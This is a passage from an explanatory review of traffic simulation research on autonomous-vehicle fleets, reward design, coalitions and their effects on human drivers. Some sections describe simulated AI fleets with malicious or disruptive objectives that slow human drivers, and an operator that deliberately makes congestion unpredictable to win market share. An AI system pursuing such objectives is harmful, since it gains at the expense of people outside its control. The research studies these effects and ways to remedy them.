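| 400 | 260 / 140 | 15.00 | 15.00 | 15.00 |
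| 600 | 369 / 231 | 14.96 | 14.77 | 14.88 |

When the fleet has about 400 cars, the operator's best split is the one the human drivers already use, so replacing them changes nothing. A smaller fleet sends a larger fraction of its cars over A than the humans do, which saves the fleet time but delays the human drivers. A larger fleet sends a smaller fraction, because delays on A now fall mostly on its own cars. Human drivers then gain more than the fleet does, because a larger share of them use A, which now has less traffic.

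### How the simulated drivers choose and learn

Real drivers adjust at least a little, and *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers* models how. Each simulated driver keeps an estimate of the travel time on both routes. After each trip, the estimate for the route taken becomes 80% the old estimate and 20% that day's travel time. The estimate for the other route doesn't change, because drivers learn only from experience. If route A becomes a minute slower for good, the estimate of a driver who uses it every day reflects about two-thirds of the change after five trips.

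Each driver also has a fixed personal taste for each route, measured in minutes. The driver adds it to the estimated travel time and picks the route with the lower total on 95% of days. On the remaining 5%, the driver randomly explores the other route. Someone who has settled on B therefore tries A about once in twenty trips, and each try moves their estimate only a fifth of the way towards the actual travel time.

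Under the paper's formulas, the default tastes are so strong that nearly a third of drivers would prefer B even if it were four minutes slower, a large difference on a 15-minute trip. With random exploration included, about 664 of the 1,000 drivers should settle on route A, close to the 650 in the example above.

The simulation starts with human drivers only. Their choices settle over the first 100 days, and travel times from the next 100 serve as the baseline. After day 200, a fleet replaces a chosen share of the drivers. The system gets another 100 days to settle, and the comparison uses travel times from days 301 to 400. Apart from route choice, the fleet cars drive exactly like the human-driven ones, so any change in travel times comes from routing.

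This operator predicts the human drivers' choices perfectly every morning, but the researchers concede that real fleets will have less precise information. Perfect prediction probably adds little for a fleet that only wants short trips, though. If 900 drivers each stray from their usual route one day in twenty, the number on A typically varies by six or seven cars a day, so the previous day's count would work almost as well.

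### What five kinds of fleet do

The operator pursued one of five objectives, each a different weighting of the fleet's total travel time and the humans' total travel time. With human habits fixed as before, the five objectives produce only three different plans for a fleet of 100.

| Objective | Fleet cars on A / B | Fleet's average trip (minutes) | Human drivers' average trip |
|---|---|---|---|
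| Selfish: keep the fleet's total low | 100 / 0 | 14.4 | 15.4 |
| Malicious: make the humans' total high | 100 / 0 | 14.4 | 15.4 |
| Disruptive: do both, with nine times the weight on harm | 100 / 0 | 14.4 | 15.4 |
| Social: keep everyone's total low | 12 / 88 | 18.0 | 14.5 |
| Altruistic: keep the humans' total low | 0 / 100 | 19.0 | 14.4 |

A human driver couldn't tell from these trips whether the operator was trying to save its customers time or to slow everyone else down. In the simulation, too, small malicious and disruptive fleets behaved much like selfish ones, speeding up their own cars while slowing the human drivers. Small social fleets sent every car over B, which made their own trips longer.

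Fleets with different objectives behave more differently as they grow. A selfish fleet sends a smaller fraction of its cars over route A as it grows, reaching the system optimum of about 0.6 when it includes every driver. A social fleet can reach the optimum with fewer cars. An altruistic fleet takes whichever route is slower and leaves the other to human drivers, so its own members' travel times rise steeply as the fleet grows.

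Large malicious and disruptive fleets made traffic swing from day to day, and travel times rose for everyone. Only in this part of the experiment does slow learning matter more than preferences. The operator can rearrange its cars overnight, while the simulated drivers take days to revise their estimates, so it can keep shifting the congestion before they catch up.

In the researchers' simulations, human drivers gain more than a selfish fleet once the fleet's share exceeds about 25%. The earlier calculation for drivers with fixed habits gave a threshold of about 40%. Letting drivers settle according to the study's default tastes and exploration rate lowers it to about 31%, reasonably close to the simulated figure.

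A small fleet harms human drivers less when they adapt, but it still harms them. When 100 fleet cars crowd onto A, the share of human drivers there falls only from 66% to 64%, because A is still about three minutes faster than B. The only drivers who switch are those who already liked B almost enough to accept the earlier gap of nearly four minutes. By this calculation, human drivers lose about 15 seconds each and fleet cars save about 55 seconds each.

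The paper's results and discussion disagree on whether the members of a large selfish fleet gain at all. The results section reports that large fleets travel more slowly than the drivers they replaced, but the discussion describes the same fleets as faster. The effect may be too small to matter. With the default tastes, a fleet of 600 is less than three seconds slower than the drivers it replaced, while the remaining human drivers save half a minute because some of them move onto route A as the fleet clears it.

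The researchers repeated the experiment ten times for selected fleet shares and found statistically significant differences. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the main results within the model, but the repetitions don't test whether real drivers learn and choose as the model assumes.

### Efficiency and equity

The study measures efficiency by the gap between the average travel time and the lowest average possible. Small selfish fleets widened this gap, and large ones narrowed it. In the example with 100 fleet cars, the gap grew from 11 seconds to 29.

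The equity gap, or spread of travel times, falls from 2.1 minutes to 1.4 when the 100 fleet cars join route A, because the two routes become more alike. Traffic is fairer by this measure, although the human drivers are worse off and the fleet cars better off. The measure doesn't reflect who gained or what they had before. With a fleet of 600, the gap rises to 2.6 minutes even though the average human trip is shorter. A regulator who watched only this number would therefore penalise the larger fleet, which helps human drivers on average, instead of the smaller one, which harms them.

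### Stronger tastes and heavier traffic

The researchers varied the strength of drivers' tastes from negligible to so strong that choices looked random. When tastes were weak and drivers took the route they expected to be faster, a selfish fleet shortened trips for both itself and human drivers, and human drivers gained more. Wan proved the same pattern for drivers who re-route freely. When tastes were strong, small fleets gained a lot and human drivers tended to lose slightly.

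In the extreme case, the fleet gains without slowing the human drivers on average. If tastes split the 1,000 drivers evenly, trips take 10.0 minutes on A and 20.9 on B, an average of 15.4. If 100 of those drivers are replaced by a fleet that takes route A, the fleet's trips take 11.1 minutes and the human drivers still average 15.4. Too few people were using A, so the fleet improves the use of the roads by going there. Whether a small fleet harms human drivers therefore depends on how habit had divided them between the routes, and the harm is greatest when that division happened to be good for traffic as a whole.

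Congestion matters for a similar reason. The researchers ran between 250 and 2,600 drivers through the same network, with tastes at their default strength. In light traffic, a selfish fleet shortened its own trips considerably but lengthened those of human drivers, more so as its share grew. With 250 drivers, about 43 would take route B out of taste or exploration, although A is nine minutes faster. A fleet of 50 that always takes A would average 5.9 minutes instead of 7.4, mainly because it avoids the longer road. The other drivers would lose about three seconds each if they kept to their routes.

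In very heavy traffic, a fleet made almost no difference. With 2,600 drivers, trips take about 46 minutes, and a small shift in traffic changes travel times considerably. Drivers' tastes then leave the two routes' travel times only about a minute apart, close to the user equilibrium. Wan's threshold formula helps explain why a fleet has so little effect from there. With free re-routing, a fleet on this network would need about 2,255 of the 2,600 cars before it could change travel times.

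The evidence for traffic between these extremes is less clear. The main text says fleet cars are faster than human drivers there, by a margin that grows with fleet size, but the corresponding figure's caption says the opposite. The caption fits the main experiment better, since with 1,000 drivers the humans gained more once the fleet was large.

The researchers argue that fleets would have a greater advantage in a real city, where there are more routes to exploit and drivers are further from equilibrium than in the simulation. However, they also note that new technology may give human drivers better information. Drivers who follow a navigation app make fewer mistaken estimates and perhaps have weaker habits. According to the study's results, this leaves less for a small fleet to exploit.

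They attribute the fleet's advantage to deciding collectively, having better information, predicting human choices, judging travel times without error and adapting at once. Only the first of these requires a coalition. A single AV with good data and no favourite road would also take route A.

### When drivers can join or leave

In another experiment, people could switch between driving themselves and riding with the fleet. Each day, they compared the perceived travel time on their better route as drivers with the time they expected as fleet members. They considered switching only if it would save more than a minute, and the daily chance of switching rose with the saving, to 13% for two minutes and 50% for ten. A discount factor on fleet travel time represented the other benefits of not having to drive. At 0.8, for example, ten minutes in a fleet car felt like eight.

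The fleet's initial size had little effect on its final size. With a selfish fleet and no discount, membership settled at around 20%. Members had shorter trips than before and the remaining human drivers had longer ones, as in the experiment with a fixed fleet of that size. The fleet grew when being driven was more attractive. At a discount factor of 0.8, members accepted longer trips than before, while the remaining human drivers had shorter ones.

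Malicious and disruptive fleets ended up with the most members in a range of settings. An operator can attract customers by making the alternative worse, so competition for customers could push it towards an objective that harms outsiders, even if it doesn't want to harm anyone. This result depends heavily on the switching rule, which the researchers describe as a simplified model of behaviour that is poorly understood.

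### AVs that learn separately in Csömör

Akman and colleagues simulated AVs in Csömör that had no central operator and more routes to learn. The 1,200 drivers travelled between two origins and two destinations, with three routes for each origin-destination pair. Without traffic, these trips took between 0.7 and 3.2 minutes. A detailed traffic simulator modelled the junctions, where some roads had priority over others.

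Human drivers learned alone for 1,000 simulated days. The researchers then turned 377 of them into AVs and froze the remaining drivers' estimates for 3,000 days while the AVs trained. This phase was meant to represent training in a simulator before the cars go on the road. For the last 2,000 days, the drivers and AVs learned at the same time. Each AV had its own neural network and trained only on its own experience.

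The researchers tested six objectives, with three runs of each. The table compares the last 100 days with the last 100 days before the AVs arrived. A positive number means shorter trips.

| AVs' objective | AVs' travel time saved | Human drivers' travel time saved | Everyone's travel time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish (own trip) | 4.57% | −0.70% | 0.96% |
| Collaborative (own trip and AVs' mean) | 4.28% | −0.71% | 0.86% |
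| Competitive (own trip, minus humans' mean) | 4.59% | −0.75% | 0.93% |
| Social (own trip and everyone's mean) | 4.21% | −0.66% | 0.87% |
| Altruistic (everyone's mean) | −23.06% | 0.27% | −7.06% |
| Malicious (minus humans' mean) | −36.29% | −5.43% | −15.12% |

With an individual objective, the AVs saved 4.57% and the human drivers lost 0.70%. Adding a group term changed these figures to 4.28% and 0.71%. These results, from three runs, don't show whether a group reward harms human drivers. AVs that ignored their group did about as much harm, and the experiment didn't test a reward that truly summed the fleet's costs.

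A simpler explanation for the first four rows is that AVs are more consistent than the simulated human drivers, who choose partly at random. If the model measures time in minutes, as its list of routes does, a driver choosing between two routes one minute apart would take the slower one on 31% to 45% of days. An AV can gain just by always taking the faster one. The researchers examined one of the four trips in detail. On that trip, AVs that counted their own travel time crowded onto the best routes, and slightly more human drivers ended up on the worst one.

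Human drivers lost only a little over a second on average on a three-minute trip, but the effect depended on where they were going. Some groups became slower, while others were unaffected or even gained. Total travel time fell in all four cases, whereas small selfish fleets on the river network raised it. In Ingolstadt, where Psarou and colleagues made 40% of vehicles selfish AVs, other vehicles' travel times rose by 1.7%.

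The altruistic AVs, which were meant to shorten everyone's trips, made the average trip 7% longer. This looks like a credit assignment failure. One car's route barely changes the mean of all trips, so many AVs may never have learned which routes helped. Human drivers' trips became 0.27% shorter, probably because AVs that settled on poor routes left more room on the good ones.

That failure makes the malicious result harder to interpret. Human drivers lost 5.43%, so the malicious AVs learned something about obstructing them. These AVs used the longest route more than other AVs did, and the researchers suggest this is because it has priority at an important junction, so cars on it can hold up a queue on the other roads. But the malicious AVs' own loss of 36.29% may partly reflect confusion, since the altruistic AVs also lost a lot of time without trying to harm anyone. The malicious AVs became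 more effective once the human drivers resumed learning, which suggests that adaptation doesn't always protect outsiders.

### Fleets that compete for customers

An operator paid per customer may care more about how many people join than about how long they travel. *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos* (Jamróz, Kucharski and Watling, 2025) studies a fleet that tries to attract everyone. Each person compares the expected time of driving alone on the fastest route with the average time the fleet offers. They first multiply the fleet's time by a personal factor, which is below 1 for people who enjoy being driven and above 1 for people who dislike it.

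Competition for customers can be good for traffic. Suppose two roads take 1 + 2x and 2 + x, where x is the share of traffic on that road. The system optimum puts half the traffic on each, which gives trips of 2 and 2.5. Suppose also that time in a fleet car feels as long as it is to half the population, and at most 0.8 times as long to the other half. The fleet can put the first half on the fast road every day and the second half on the slow one. A trip of 2.5 then feels like 2 or less to the second group, so nobody would rather drive alone, and traffic stays at the optimum.

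People with a factor above 1 are harder to keep in the fleet. If the fleet follows the same pattern every day, they can learn which route is fastest and drive it themselves, so no offer from the operator will keep them. The operator can prevent this by making the fastest route unpredictable.

Suppose two identical roads each take 1 + x, where x is the share of traffic on that road. 90% of drivers have a factor of 0.7 and 10% have a factor of 1.3. Every morning, the operator in effect picks one road at random for the 90% and sends the reluctant 10% down the other. The crowded road takes 1.9 and the uncrowded one takes 1.1.

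| | Actual trip in the fleet | How long it feels | Expected trip driving alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant 10% | 1.1 | 1.43 | 1.5 |
| Enthusiastic 90% | 1.9 | 1.33 | 1.5 |

Nobody has a reason to leave the fleet. An independent driver doesn't know which road will be crowded, so either choice takes 1.5 on average. The enthusiasts spend every morning in the traffic jam, and because they tolerate it, the operator can offer the others a clear road.

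The average trip is now 1.82, compared with 1.5 if traffic were split evenly. A fleet that minimised the sum of its members' travel times would choose the even split, which would also lower the sum of perceived travel times. The unpredictable traffic therefore comes from pursuing market share, which conflicts with the group reward.

For an independent driver, the average trip in this example is no longer than with an even split, because travel time rises linearly with traffic. On roads where each extra vehicle adds more delay than the last, the average trip also gets longer. If travel time on each road were 1 + x² instead, the expected trip would rise from 1.25 with an even split to 1.41.

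Unpredictable travel times do additional harm to drivers who have to arrive on time. Suppose one unit is 20 minutes, so that a trip takes either 22 or 38 minutes with equal probability, and arriving a minute late is twice as bad as arriving a minute early. The driver's best plan is to leave 38 minutes ahead every day and arrive 16 minutes early on half of them. With these penalties, allowing for the slow trip is the better plan whenever slow days come more than one time in three. Ordinary accidents are rarer than that, but a fleet could deliberately cause slow days that often.

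Jamróz and colleagues also describe how a new operator might reach this position. It first copies the routes people already take, and the enthusiasts join because they like being driven. Once it has 90% of the traffic, it starts picking one of the two roads at random and sending all its cars down it. The remaining drivers can't predict which road it will pick, so they split evenly, and their expected trip is 1.5. The operator then offers them a trip of at most 1.1, and they join as well.

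This is a worked example rather than a simulation. It assumes that the routes are parallel and that people can switch between driving alone and joining the fleet with almost no effort. It also assumes that the operator knows, or can estimate well, how each person feels about AVs. The most important assumption is that outsiders don't learn the day's pattern before they choose a road.

If a traffic app showed which road was clear, a driver could leave the fleet and take that road in 1.1. Staying in the fleet feels like 1.43 to reluctant members and 1.33 to enthusiasts, so both groups would start to leave. The strategy could still work against people who set off before the fleet's cars have filled either road, because a live traffic map can't show a jam that hasn't formed yet.

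## Coalitions that choose their own members

An operator routes every car in its fleet, and a customer who dislikes the result can only leave. Cars that communicate might also form coalitions by themselves, inviting only the cars needed to make a plan work. Without an operator to give orders, a car has a reason to join only if it gains from the plan.

### When drivers gain only together

At a user equilibrium, no driver can gain by changing route alone, but several drivers might gain by changing together. A strong equilibrium is a state from which no group can deviate together so that every member gains. In *Strong Nash Equilibria in Games with the Lexicographical Improvement Property*, Harks, Klimm and Möhring (2009) credit the idea to the game theorist Robert Aumann and note that such a deviation may leave players outside the group worse off.

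*Strong equilibrium in network congestion games* (Holzman and Monderer, 2014) gives an example with two drivers and two roads. Road a has a cost of 0 for a driver who uses it alone, but 2 for each driver if both use it. Road b has a cost of 3 for a driver alone and 1 for each if both use it. Road a is better for each driver whatever the other does, so both take it and each has a cost of 2. If they moved to road b together, each would have a cost of 1.

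The joint move works because road b gets faster when a second driver joins. If roads only get slower as traffic grows, Holzman and Monderer prove that every Nash equilibrium on parallel routes is also strong. On the river network, suppose some drivers at the user equilibrium switch routes together. If one route ends up with more cars than before, at least one driver has switched to it. That driver's trip takes at least as long as if they had switched alone, and at equilibrium switching alone doesn't shorten the trip. If both routes end up with the same number of cars as before, the drivers have only swapped places, so they can't all have moved to the faster route.

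Yet the fleet of 500 lowered its total travel time on this network, because 209 members saved 81 seconds each while the other 291 lost 35 seconds each. A group reward allows this trade, but a requirement that every member of the coalition gain would rule it out.

The two tests can disagree even when no member loses. Suppose there are two identical roads, and a trip on either takes one minute for each car using it. Cars P and Q share one road, and car R uses the other alone. If P moves to R's road, its own trip still takes 2 minutes, Q's falls from 2 to 1, and R's rises from 1 to 2. P gains nothing, so the original state is a strong equilibrium. But if P and Q share a group reward, moving P improves that reward from −4 to −3, even though it makes R's trip longer.

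Caskurlu, Ekici and Kizilkaya (2020), in *On Singleton Congestion Games with Resilience Against Collusion*, discuss a stricter standard, under which a state is stable only if no coalition has a move like P's, in which somebody gains and no member loses. Few games have a state that meets this standard. Even this game has none, because whichever two cars share a road can make the same move.

### A club that helps outsiders

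On networks more complicated than parallel routes, ordinary congestion can be enough for a group to gain together. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) studies this kind of inefficiency on the Braess network and compares it to the prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose 20 cars use such a network. The northern route starts with a narrow section and ends with a wide one, while the southern route starts wide and ends narrow. A narrow section takes one minute for every car on it, and a wide section always takes 25 minutes. A link that takes no time lets cars use both narrow sections and avoid the wide ones. All 20 cars use the link, and each trip takes 40 minutes. If one car switched to either the northern or the southern route, its trip would take 45 minutes.

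Now 12 cars agree to avoid the link, with six on each route. Each narrow section then carries 14 cars, so members take 39 minutes, while the eight cars still using the link take 28. The agreement saves each member one minute and each outsider 12.

A member who went back to the link would take 29 minutes, so the agreement is fragile. Harks and colleagues describe a weaker form of stability, the coalition-proof equilibrium, which only has to withstand deviations that no subgroup of the deviating coalition would then abandon. The original state, with everybody on the link, is coalition-proof but not a strong equilibrium.

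### Searching for clubs

Kucharski, Psarou and Descormier (2026), in *Equilibria in routing games with connected autonomous vehicles will not be strong*, look for such coalitions in simulated traffic, and call them clubs. A club has at least two members and meets two conditions:

- No member would gain by leaving the equilibrium alone.
- Every member gains if they all leave it together.

The network has two routes between the same two points, and 15 vehicles use it. Five are human-driven and always take Route 0, the shorter one. The other ten are autonomous vehicles (AVs), numbered 0 to 9, which can take either route. At the starting equilibrium, all 15 vehicles use Route 0, which is also the system optimum.

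The search uses travel times simulated for all 1,024 (2¹⁰) combinations of choices that ten AVs can make between two routes. For each of the 1,013 possible groups of two or more AVs, the algorithm looks up the travel times that would result if only those cars switched routes. If every member's trip gets shorter, the group goes on the list of clubs. If the list stays empty, the equilibrium is strong.

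Each additional AV doubles the number of simulations. At one second per simulation, ten AVs would take 17 minutes and 30 would take 34 years. More routes require even more simulations, because each group then has several ways to deviate. The method can show that a club exists in a small example, but it can't be used to work out which clubs the cars in a city should form.

### Cars 1, 5 and 6

The search leads to a club of cars 1, 5 and 6. The table shows travel times in seconds before and after they switch to Route 1, and in three later states as other cars react.

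| AVs on Route 1 | Car 0 | Car 1 | Car 5 | Car 6 | Car 7 | Mean of all ten AVs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 58 | 59 | 59 | 51 | 48.3 |
| 1, 5, 6 | 77 | 52 | 52 | 57 | 59 | 56.6 |
| 1, 5, 6, 7 | 77 | 52 | 53 | 57 | 52 | 55.8 |
| 0, 1, 5, 6, 7 | 53 | 53 | 53 | 57 | 71 | 55.1 |
| 0, 1, 5, 6 | 53 | 53 | 53 | 57 | 60 | 54.4 |

The three coalition members save 6, 7 and 2 seconds. The other seven AVs lose 98 seconds in total, including 50 lost by car 0. Human drivers do slightly worse than the AVs on average, because they are all on Route 0.

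Kucharski and colleagues report a 30% rise in travel times, but the AVs' mean travel time rises by only 17%. The 30% figure is probably an average of each vehicle's percentage change, which gives a lot of weight to car 0, whose trip takes nearly three times as long as before.

### Whose time the reward counts

The cars' travel times show what different group rewards would favour, although the researchers didn't train the cars on a group reward. The next table gives the total travel time for each of four possible groups, before and after cars 1, 5 and 6 switch.

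| Cars in the group | Total with all on Route 0 (seconds) | Total with 1, 5 and 6 on Route 1 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 6 | 176 | 161 | Switch |
| 1, 5, 6, 7 | 227 | 220 | Switch |
| 0, 1, 5, 6 | 203 | 238 | Stay |
| All ten AVs | 483 | 566 | Stay |

The switch cuts the three members' total travel time by 15 seconds but adds 83 seconds to the total for all ten AVs. Whether the three cars switch therefore depends on whether the designer sums the reward over the three members or over all ten AVs.

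The size of the group matters less than who is in it. Adding car 7 to the original three leaves the decision unchanged, but adding car 0 reverses it, because car 0 bears about half of the cost. A designer could prevent this coalition without counting everyone's costs, but would need to know in advance which car it would hurt most. In a city, that car would change with every junction and departure time.

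### The traffic light

The club gains because an adaptive traffic light adjusts its timing to the number of vehicles using each route. Each 50-second cycle has 10 seconds for changeovers and 40 seconds of green, which the two routes share.

| Vehicles on Route 1 | Green for Route 0 (seconds) | Green for Route 1 (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 3 | 21 | 19 |
| 3 or more | 9 | 31 |

One car on Route 1 does not change the light, but three cars add 12 seconds of green. Route 1 therefore gets faster when enough cars join, like road b in Holzman and Monderer's example. Car 0 loses 50 seconds, which is one full signal cycle, so the shorter green on Route 0 probably made it wait for the next green light.

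The rule is crude. Once the club has moved, Route 1 carries a fifth of the vehicles but gets more than three-quarters of the green time, while a light that divided the green in proportion to traffic would give it 8 seconds. Kucharski and colleagues chose the rule to demonstrate the effect and describe their setting as abstract, so the example is weak evidence of how real adaptive signals would respond to three extra cars.

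With fixed signals, no club can form on this network. The researchers sketch a proof by contradiction. If a club existed, its last member to drive through would gain by taking Route 1 behind the other members. Had that car switched alone, Route 1 would have been empty and its trip at least as fast, because cars ahead can only slow it down. So it would have gained by switching alone, which contradicts the assumption that the starting state was a Nash equilibrium.

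The light adjusts overnight, based on the previous day's traffic, so on the club's first day the three cars start using Route 1 while the old timings still apply. The proof implies that at least one of them can't gain that morning. The members have to accept this for a day to change the light.

The researchers conclude that they needed the adaptive light to produce a club. This conclusion holds for a network with two routes, one of which starts empty. But the 12 cars on the Braess network formed a club without a traffic light, so fixed signals wouldn't rule out clubs in a real city.

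The researchers also used only one adaptive signal rule on one small network, so we can't tell from their result how common clubs would be on ordinary roads.

### When other cars join

A coalition can choose its members, but it can't keep other cars off a public road. After cars 1, 5 and 6 move, car 0 can follow them and cut its trip from 77 seconds to 53, or car 7 can follow them and cut its trip from 59 seconds to 52. If both follow, car 7's trip takes 71 seconds, and it does better by going back to Route 0.

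Whichever car joins first, the process ends with cars 0, 1, 5 and 6 on Route 1. No AV can then gain by switching alone. The three founders still save 13 of their original 15 seconds, but the ten AVs together take 61 seconds longer than before the coalition formed. Car 0 still takes almost twice its original time, even though it has joined the coalition.

Cars 0, 1, 5 and 6 couldn't have agreed to this state at the start, because car 0 would have had to accept a trip of 53 seconds instead of 27. Car 0 joins only because the club has already made Route 0 worse.

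Kucharski and colleagues call the final state a strong equilibrium, but they tested only whether single cars would switch and didn't rerun the club search from that state. They also kept the human drivers on Route 0 throughout. Some of those drivers might have gained by moving to Route 1, which would have changed the outcome again.

The researchers say they don't know how clubs would form in practice, but they suggest one possible process. One AV acts as leader and knows every car's travel time under every combination of choices. It picks a club that it would gain from and invites the other members, who accept because they gain too.

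The experiment therefore shows that a club can exist in a simulation with 15 vehicles, two routes and travel times that the leader knows exactly. It doesn't show that AVs would discover one. Learning algorithms that struggled with much simpler routing problems would have to find a move that benefits the cars only if three of them make it on the same day, and the benefit starts only the following day.

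### Whether members stay

Economists have studied similar questions about firms, since a cartel also affects companies that don't belong to it. In *A Theory of Endogenous Coalition Structures*, Ray and Vohra (1999) argue that a firm deciding whether to leave a coalition has to predict what the remaining members will do.

In one example, three identical firms choose how much to sell. With profits scaled to whole numbers, each earns 12 if all three cooperate. If one leaves and the other two stay together, the leaver earns 16 and the others earn 8 each. But either of those two would then do better alone. Once they split up, all three earn 9, less than the 12 the leaver started with, so a firm that looks ahead will stay.

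In their other example, three people pay for something that benefits all of them, and each gets a net benefit of 1. If one stops contributing, the other two carry on, because they get 0.25 each by continuing together and nothing if they stop too. The one who left gets 2, so the three-person coalition is hard to sustain.

Both cases can occur on the Braess network. In the club of 12, a member of the northern group who returns to the link takes 29 minutes that day instead of 39. But the six members on the southern route then take 40 minutes, the same as with no club, so they have no reason to continue. If the club breaks up, the member who left also goes back to taking 40 minutes.

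If all 20 cars avoid the link instead, each takes 35 minutes. A car that leaves the club takes 21, while the others take 35 or 36, still well below 40, so they have reason to keep avoiding the link. This makes leaving more attractive. A club that needs every member can therefore be more stable than a larger one that saves more time. The three-car club at the traffic light also needs every member, because the light returns to its old timing if one car leaves.

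Bloch (1996), in *Sequential Formation of Coalitions in Games with Externalities and Fixed Payoff Division*, models players who propose coalitions one after another. A coalition forms if everyone invited accepts, and its members then can't leave or admit anyone else. Bloch contrasts this with a procedure by Yi and Shin, in which all players announce the coalition they want, and a coalition forms only if all its members name it. The two procedures generally lead to very different coalitions.

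Neither fits the traffic-light club well. A contract could bind the club's members for a month, but it couldn't stop car 0 from turning onto Route 1. Bloch's model also fixes in advance how members divide their gains, much as travel times do for cars that can't pay one another.

### Paying members who lose

A group's total travel time can fall even though some members' trips get longer. If cars 1, 5, 6 and 7 all move to Route 1 together, their total drops from 227 seconds to 214, but car 7's trip gets a second longer. Car 7 would refuse, so these four don't form a club, although the move would improve their group reward.

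The cars can't solve the problem by transferring travel time. Car 1 saves 6 seconds, but it can't give any of them to car 7. Kucharski and colleagues point out that each car's arrival time is purely individual, so they avoid direct comparisons with theories in which members divide a common gain.

Members can, however, pay each other. If everyone values an hour at £12, car 7 needs a third of a penny to make up for its lost second, and the other three have gained about 5p between them. With such payments, a coalition only needs a plan that lowers its members' total cost in money, even if some trips get longer. A group reward sets the same goal when everyone's time has the same value.

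The fleet of 500 on the river network could use the same method. Its 209 members on route A could each pay the equivalent of 48 seconds, which would fully compensate the 291 on route B and still leave those on route A 33 seconds ahead. Taking turns would also work, but payments suit members who travel only once. Neither method removes the incentive to leave the fleet and drive alone on the faster route.

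Payments could also prevent a harmful club or break one up. The three founders of the traffic-light club gain 15 seconds between them, while car 0 loses 50. Car 0 could offer them a payment worth 20 seconds to stay on Route 0, and all four would be better off than with the club. Even after car 0 has joined them on Route 1, if all four returned to Route 0, car 0 would save 26 seconds and the other three would lose only 13 between them. The state labelled a strong equilibrium would therefore not be stable if these four cars could pay one another.

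Such payments could also reward threats. If car 0 pays three cars not to form a club, other cars have a reason to look for clubs that would hurt another car. Ray and Vohra note that free renegotiation of binding agreements should lead to an efficient outcome, but they also ask what makes a player's threat to leave credible if the player never leaves.

### Mergers that benefit outsiders

A coalition can lose even when it makes the best choice for its members, because outsiders respond. *Losses from Merger* (Salant, Switzer and Reynolds, 1980) showed this for firms that sell the same product and choose how much to produce.

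Suppose five identical firms earn 4 each. If some of them merge, the merged firm behaves as a single competitor.

| Firms that merge | Their joint profit before | Their joint profit after | Each outsider's profit before | Each outsider's profit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 8 | 5.8 | 4 | 5.8 |
| 3 of 5 | 12 | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| 4 of 5 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| All 5 | 20 | 36 | none | none |

The merged firm cuts production to keep the price up. The outsiders then produce more, which pushes the price back down and takes sales from the merged firm. This model assumes a straight-line demand curve and constant production costs. Under those assumptions, a merger of fewer than 80% of the firms always loses money, and in a large enough industry even a merger of 98% of them can lose money.

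The merged firm loses because it treats the outsiders' output as fixed when it chooses its own. A fleet that minimises its members' total travel time also treats other vehicles' routes as fixed. For the same reason, the company that gained by splitting its traffic between two managers would lose that gain if it merged the two halves again.

Salant and colleagues add that even when a merger would be profitable, each firm may prefer to stay out and benefit while the others merge. Their result applies when firms compete on quantity. If firms compete on price instead, mergers benefit the firms that merge, although outsiders still gain more.

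The outsiders in these models are rival firms. Their customers are outside the coalition too, and they pay a higher price after the merger.

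## Making a fleet count the costs of outsiders

A fleet has no incentive to limit the delays it causes other people, just as a merged firm has no incentive to spare its customers higher prices. This can be changed by including outsiders' delays in the fleet's reward, charging the operator for them, or forbidding the operator to cause them.

On the river network, all three remedies can lead to the same routes. Suppose again that a fleet of 100 joins 900 human drivers who keep to their routes out of habit, 585 on A and 315 on B. Before the fleet arrived, the average trip took 15.0 minutes. The operator now minimises the fleet's total travel time plus β times the human drivers' total.

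| β | Fleet cars on A / B | Fleet's average trip (minutes) | Human drivers' average trip | Everyone's average trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 / 0 | 14.38 | 15.41 | 15.31 |
| 0.1 | 90 / 10 | 14.45 | 15.29 | 15.21 |
| 0.33 | 65 / 35 | 15.00 | 15.00 | 15.00 |
| 1 | 12 / 88 | 18.00 | 14.47 | 14.82 |

A rule that the average human trip mustn't exceed 15.0 minutes would also produce the 65/35 split. So would a bill for a third of every minute that the fleet costs human drivers. (These figures, like the others for the river network in this section, come from the published travel-time formulas.)

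The remedies require different information. To include outsiders in the reward, the designer has to estimate each car's effect on them, and the operator has to agree to use that reward. A charge doesn't require changes to the operator's software, but someone has to set a price for delay. A rule requires a baseline, which here is the 15.0 minutes that trips took before the fleet arrived.

### A social term in Ingolstadt and Provins

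Psarou and colleagues tested the first remedy on two real road networks. They simulated 1,035 vehicles in Ingolstadt and 523 in Provins, each making the same trip every day with four routes to choose from. Human drivers learned for 300 days, then AVs replaced some of them. The remaining drivers stopped learning, and each picked a daily route at random from a fixed distribution based on what they had learned.

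The AVs trained for 10,000 simulated days, or 27 years of daily trips. Each learned separately with REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes a choice more likely after it has earned a high reward. The researchers then switched learning off and measured travel times for 100 days. The reward for AV i was

rᵢ = −eᵢ − β mᵢ

Here eᵢ is the AV's own travel time and mᵢ is its marginal cost to all other vehicles, human-driven or not. The researchers measured mᵢ with reruns, as in Saint-Arnoult. Each AV has an individual reward with a social term, so the experiment didn't test a fleet that minimises its members' total travel time.

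The table shows the change in travel times in Ingolstadt when 40% of vehicles were AVs. Positive numbers mean quicker trips than before the AVs arrived, and brackets show standard deviations over three repetitions. The last row is calculated from differences the researchers report, so it is approximate.

| β | Human drivers | AVs | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.66% (0.19) | +3.74% (0.75) | +0.50% (0.41) |
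| 0.1 | −1.06% (0.17) | +3.79% (0.71) | +0.88% (0.39) |
| 0.2 | about −1.0% | about +2.5% | about +0.4% |

With β at 0.1, human drivers lost about a third less than they did with selfish AVs. This is the clearest result because the 0.60-point improvement is more than three times the standard deviation. Human drivers were still worse off than before the AVs were introduced.

Psarou and colleagues also report that the AVs did better with the social term. The gain was only 0.05 points, with a standard deviation of more than 0.7, so it's safer to conclude that a small social weight did the AVs no measurable harm. The improvement for everyone, 0.38 points, is about one standard deviation. The researchers describe the effect as consistent across repetitions and in both cities. If the results for both rewards rose and fell together from one repetition to the next, the comparison between them would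 be more reliable than the separate standard deviations suggest, but the researchers don't report the spread of the differences.

### Why a heavier weight made traffic worse

At β = 0.2, human drivers gained another 0.1 points and the AVs lost 1.3, so the average for everyone was slightly worse than with no social term. AV trips were also longer, and overall results worse, at β = 0.5 in Ingolstadt and at β = 1 in Provins.

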